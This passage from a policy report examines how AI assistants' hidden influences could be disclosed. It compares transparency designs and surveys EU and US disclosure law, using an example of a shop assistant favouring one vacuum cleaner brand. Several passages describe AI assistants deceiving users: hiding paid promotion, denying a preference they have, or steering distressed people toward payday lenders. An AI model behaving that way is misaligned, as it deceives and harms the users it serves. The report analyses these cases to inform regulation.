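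For decisions about people, Cofone and Strandburg similarly suggest that organisations publish their systems' error rates and how outcomes differ between groups, since these figures reveal no secrets. Suspicious figures would then be grounds for demanding more disclosure. A shop could likewise publish how often its assistant recommends the brands that earn the shop the most money.

### Ratings for sources

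Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension has shown ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini, with a score beside each source the chatbot cites (NewsGuard, 2026). The extension costs $4.95 a month after a two-week trial. People without it see no scores because, as Novaknown notes, it is an add-on, not a warning built into the chatbots.

When ChatGPT cited TASS, a news agency owned by the Russian government, the extension showed a score of 15 out of 100 and advised "maximum caution". That is useful to a reader who has never heard of TASS. But the score rates the whole website, so it can't show whether a particular page supports the claim or whether the model used that page.

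Readers also have to decide whether to trust the rater. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) notes that labels in search results, such as "Highly Cited", rarely come with an explanation of their source or meaning. NewsGuard does better because subscribers can open a "Nutrition Label" with more detail about each site, but this takes more time.

The best evidence on such labels predates their use in chatbots. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with labels in people's social media feeds and search results. Browsing data from 968 participants showed no detectable average change after three weeks in how much news they read from low-quality sources. The labels also didn't noticeably correct false beliefs about Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement. Labels in a chatbot might work differently,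 because the reader sees them beside a specific claim.

### Telling only those who ask

An assistant could also disclose an influence only when a user asks about it. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes this for a simpler fact, whether the user is talking to an AI. A chatbot playing a character could stay in role until a user sincerely asked. The paper also considers a safe phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always produce an honest reply.

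For a shop's assistant, the equivalent would be a guaranteed honest answer to "Does the shop want you to prefer certain brands?" Users who don't ask would lose no time. But *Disclosure By Design* acknowledges that this can't help people who never think to ask, and a safe phrase helps only those who have heard of it. Asking about brands also takes more suspicion than asking whether a chatbot is human.

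### The designs compared

| Design | What it reveals | To whom | Main cost | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts with a change history | Some or all of the instructions, and edits to them | Everyone | Long texts, some help to attackers and competitors | Many users want it. In one experiment, showing a chatbot's instructions beside the chat halved its persuasive effect |
| Notice that instructions exist | That someone gave instructions, but not what they say | Every user | Easy to ignore | Labels for adverts and AI content had little or no clear effect |
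| Confidential audit | The full prompt to the auditor, a certificate to the public | Auditor and public | Fees, outdated certificates | Lin and colleagues tried their marking scheme on 88 prompts, but not certificates |
| List of every page read | Uncited pages as well as cited ones | Every user | Long lists, possible exposure of private files | Researchers have recovered such lists from ChatGPT, but the effect on readers is unknown |
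| Quoted passages beside claims | The text that should support each claim | Every user | Screen space, missing context | People caught about twice as many errors with passages as with AI explanations |
| Source-reliability labels | A rating of the website | Subscribers, in NewsGuard's case | A fee, reliance on the rater | Aslett and colleagues found no average change in news reading |
| Disclosure on request | The answer to a direct question | Those who ask | Misses people who don't ask | Effect on readers' judgement of hidden instructions unknown |

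Quoted passages have the best evidence for helping users catch factual errors, but they wouldn't reveal the shop's repair policy. A one-sentence summary of that policy above the chat might work almost as well as the full instructions and take much less time to read. The experiment that halved persuasion didn't test such a summary.

### A wrong dose at three levels of detail

One wrong answer in the experiment by Warren and colleagues gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as 500 mg twice a day. The correct answer in their materials was 100 mg twice a day. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong dose and links to a medicines guide that has the right one. Suppose also that it read a forum post recommending 500 mg, which it didn't cite, and that its context included a memory that the user has asthma. (These details are made up.)

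| What the product shows | Hurried reader | Careful reader | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer and a link | Sees that there is a source and may assume it agrees | Opens the guide and finds 100 mg | Can confirm that the citation is wrong, but not why |
| The guide's sentence beside the answer | May notice 100 mg next to 500 mg | Sees the conflict at once and can open the guide for context | Can also check whether the quotation is fair |
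| The full record of instructions, memories, searches and pages | Probably reads none of it | May find the forum post and suspect it | Can delete the post, rerun the question and measure the difference |

The quoted sentence helps a hurried reader most, but an auditor needs the full record. If the assistant gives 500 mg in 60% of runs with the forum post and in 2% without it, the post is very probably the main cause. The full record is also the worst for privacy, because anyone who sees it learns about the user's asthma. A product could therefore show everyone the quoted sentence and limit the full record to the user and, with the user's permission, an auditor.

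Showing the quoted sentence would backfire if the assistant had cited the forum post instead of the guide. The answer and the quotation would both give 500 mg, so a hurried reader would have more reason to believe the wrong dose than if they had seen no source. A careful reader might notice that the source was a forum and ask a pharmacist.

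## What does the law require providers to disclose?

No EU or US federal law gives ordinary users a general right to see an assistant's system prompt, the pages it read or the causes of its answer. Several laws require narrower disclosures, such as a notice that the user is talking to an AI or a label on a paid promotion. Their scope depends mainly on whether somebody paid for the influence and how much harm the answer could do.

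The law treats two cases quite differently. In one, the shop's system prompt contains the line "Prefer brands we can repair". In the other, which is worse, the Alder's manufacturer pays the shop, and the prompt tells the assistant to favour the Alder and not to disclose this.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025. Its "providers" include any company that puts an AI system into service under its own name, so both the shop and the company that made the model can be providers.

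Article 50 requires providers to tell people who deal directly with an AI system that it is one, by the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not delay it, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out. The Omnibus did give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the text, images and sound those systems generate. A buyer would not learn about the repair policy from either the notice or the mark.

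The Act requires much more of high-risk systems. These include systems that score people's credit or sort job applications, but not a shop's AI assistant that helps customers choose a vacuum cleaner. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, help explain its output. These instructions go to the bank or employer using the system, not to the applicant. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

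Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons for an answer. When a bank or employer bases a significant decision on a listed high-risk system, the person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Omnibus left this right's start date at 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anybody can use the right yet.

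Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, change what the person decides, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A secret instruction to recommend the Alder might well count as deceptive, but spending $300 on the second-best vacuum cleaner is hardly significant harm.

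The models that recommended payday lenders to people in financial distress are a stronger case, because Article 5 also bans exploiting someone's economic situation in a way likely to cause them significant harm. However, a ban like this doesn't require a company to show anyone its prompt.

Companies that make general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary may name large collections of web pages, but it won't show that enthusiastic reviews made a model more likely to recommend the Alder. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also agree to include the system prompt in their reports to the Commission's AI Office on their most capable models. Users don't receive these reports.

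### Decisions about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. This right applies only if software made the decision without meaningful human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Freshfields gives credit scoring as an example.

The EU's Court of Justice explained this right on 27 February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed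 the result, which is a form of the counterfactual test.

The words "actually applied" call for a faithful explanation, so a lender that let its chatbot make up a plausible reason for a refusal would probably break the rule. The Court also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

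A product recommendation rarely has such significant effects, so the vacuum cleaner buyer can't use this right. But anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which should include an assistant's stored memories. The copy would show the entry "has a dog", but it might not show that this entry changed the recommendation.

### Is a chatbot a search engine?

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires online platforms to label an advertisement whenever they show one, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give the main reasons why the user is seeing it. Article 27 requires them to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The DSA counts a service as a platform if it publishes material that its users supply, which includes social networks and marketplaces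 but not a shop that sells only its own stock.

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a very large online search engine (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Articles 26 and 27 are worded to cover platforms, so it is doubtful whether they apply to ChatGPT.

Very large search engines have other duties, which OpenAI must meet by January 2027. It will have to assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and users' well-being, among others. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* also lists independent audits and access to data for vetted researchers. OpenAI must also keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows, including who paid for them. Weeks before the designation, the company had announced that businesses would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across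 Europe, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. Auditors and researchers might then learn a lot about the pages it retrieves, but users would still see only the links under an answer. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the researchers' right of access to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

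It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly EU users of its search function, far above the 45 million threshold, but many conversations don't involve search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

### Paid promotion in the EU

The most useful EU law for the paid version of the Alder case is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which applies to any business that targets EU consumers, even one based outside the EU. It forbids hiding the commercial intent behind a practice if this is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Since 2022 it has also banned search results that don't clearly disclose payments for a higher ranking. This second rule fits the paid Alder recommendation well if a chatbot's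 reply to a shopping question counts as search results, which isn't certain.

The directive is harder to apply to the system prompt line favoring repairable brands. Nobody paid for it, and buyers can already see that a shop's assistant is there to sell them something. A marketplace with several sellers would have to disclose the main parameters behind its product rankings, and that preference could be one of them. This is probably the closest EU law comes to requiring disclosure of an unpaid preference in a system prompt. Even then, the marketplace would only have to provide a general description one click away, not explain any particular answer.

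### Federal contracts in the United States

In the United States, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to request at least four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy; a summary document about the model, system or data; guidance for users; and a way to report biased answers. None of these has to include the system prompt.

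An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and features that make a model cite its sources. It may ask resellers to disclose any prompts or filters they have added. Otherwise, a reseller's customer might see only the original developer's documents. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's parameters, where possible.

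Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The guidance doesn't cover national security systems. Providers give the information to the agency, so someone who uses a government chatbot gains no right to read its prompt. The order also doesn't apply to a shop selling to the public.

### Disguised advertising in the United States

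The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, including by shops. Under its 2015 policy statement on disguised advertising, an advertisement is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source, for instance by looking like independent advice. The FTC's Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure of a payment or other connection that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust a recommendation.

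The policy statement and the guides explain how the FTC interprets the ban, and neither was written specifically for chatbots. In a 2023 article, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI, writing that people should know if an answer steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship. The FTC has also acted against a similar practice on an ordinary website. In 2020, LendEDU, a loan comparison site that promised objective rankings, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle charges that it had sold positions in them.

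If the Alder's manufacturer paid for a recommendation that the assistant presented as impartial, the case would closely resemble LendEDU's. The shop would have to reveal the payment, but it could keep the rest of the prompt secret.

### Which reasons for recommending the Alder must the buyer learn?

The table applies these rules to several possible causes of the same recommendation. Courts have had few chances to apply most of the rules to chatbots, so some entries are predictions.

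| Why the assistant recommends the Alder | EU | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|
| The shop prefers brands it can repair | A notice that it is an AI, unless obvious, but probably nothing about the preference | Probably nothing |
| The same, but the assistant denies having a preference | The denial is probably an illegal misleading statement | The denial is probably deceptive |
| The manufacturer paid the shop | The shop must probably disclose the payment | The shop must probably disclose the payment |
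| The manufacturer bought an advertisement in ChatGPT | Users must be able to recognise it as advertising, and from January 2027 it must also appear in a public archive | Users must be able to recognise it as advertising |
| A retrieved review earns its publisher a commission | The publisher must disclose this, but the assistant has no clear duty to repeat it | The same |
| The model learned to favour the Alder in training | A general summary of the training content | Nothing |

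A website that publishes a product review can obey the law by stating at the top of the page that it earns money from sales. If an AI assistant summarises the review but leaves out that statement, the buyer sees the praise without learning that the website profits from the sale, and perhaps nobody has broken a rule.

Even when a duty clearly applies, somebody has to discover the breach. A regulator can demand the system prompt once it opens an investigation, but it first needs a reason to suspect the shop. A complaint about faint praise for rival products, as in the book experiments, would be hard to prove without the prompt.

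### Should the duties be stronger?

The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, wants consumer law to cover "all influences, designs, and interactions" that people encounter online, and to treat exploiting consumers' digital vulnerability as a breach of a company's professional duties. Under such a law, the repair line could matter even though nobody paid for it. The British experiment on chatbot persuasion gives some support for requiring more than an AI label.

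Taken literally, though, a duty to disclose "all influences" would cover almost every line in the model's context. A workable duty would need a threshold, such as requiring disclosure only of instructions that favour certain products for the operator's benefit.

Prompts don't reliably predict behaviour, as Neumann and colleagues describe, and a duty to publish them could also be evaded. A shop could move its preference from the prompt into the ranking of its search tool, then publish a prompt that doesn't mention it. Requiring companies to report how often an assistant recommends each brand would be harder to evade, but would take more work to check.

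The European Parliament and Council gave a heavier compliance burden than they had expected as one reason for delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Burges Salmon warns that OpenAI's duties under the DSA and the AI Act are not well aligned and may conflict.

These objections are strongest against a general duty to publish everything. They are much weaker against requiring a one-sentence notice that an assistant favours certain brands, particularly when the assistant is presented as an independent adviser. The notice is less urgent for a shop's own assistant, because buyers already have some reason to expect a sales pitch.

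The Commission proposed broader rules on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposed law would replace the 2005 directive and forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. Later guidance or court cases would have to settle whether a secret preference in a system prompt counts as manipulation.

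The proposal also includes rules for AI agents that enter into contracts on a consumer's behalf. These include a duty to provide information, which is meant to stop such agents from becoming "double agents", according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The definition covers software that can make decisions and act with legal effect, even if the user approves every purchase. An assistant that could order the Alder would therefore be covered, but one that only recommended it probably would not. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open how well the proposal would protect people from AI agents. As of mid-November, the European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.
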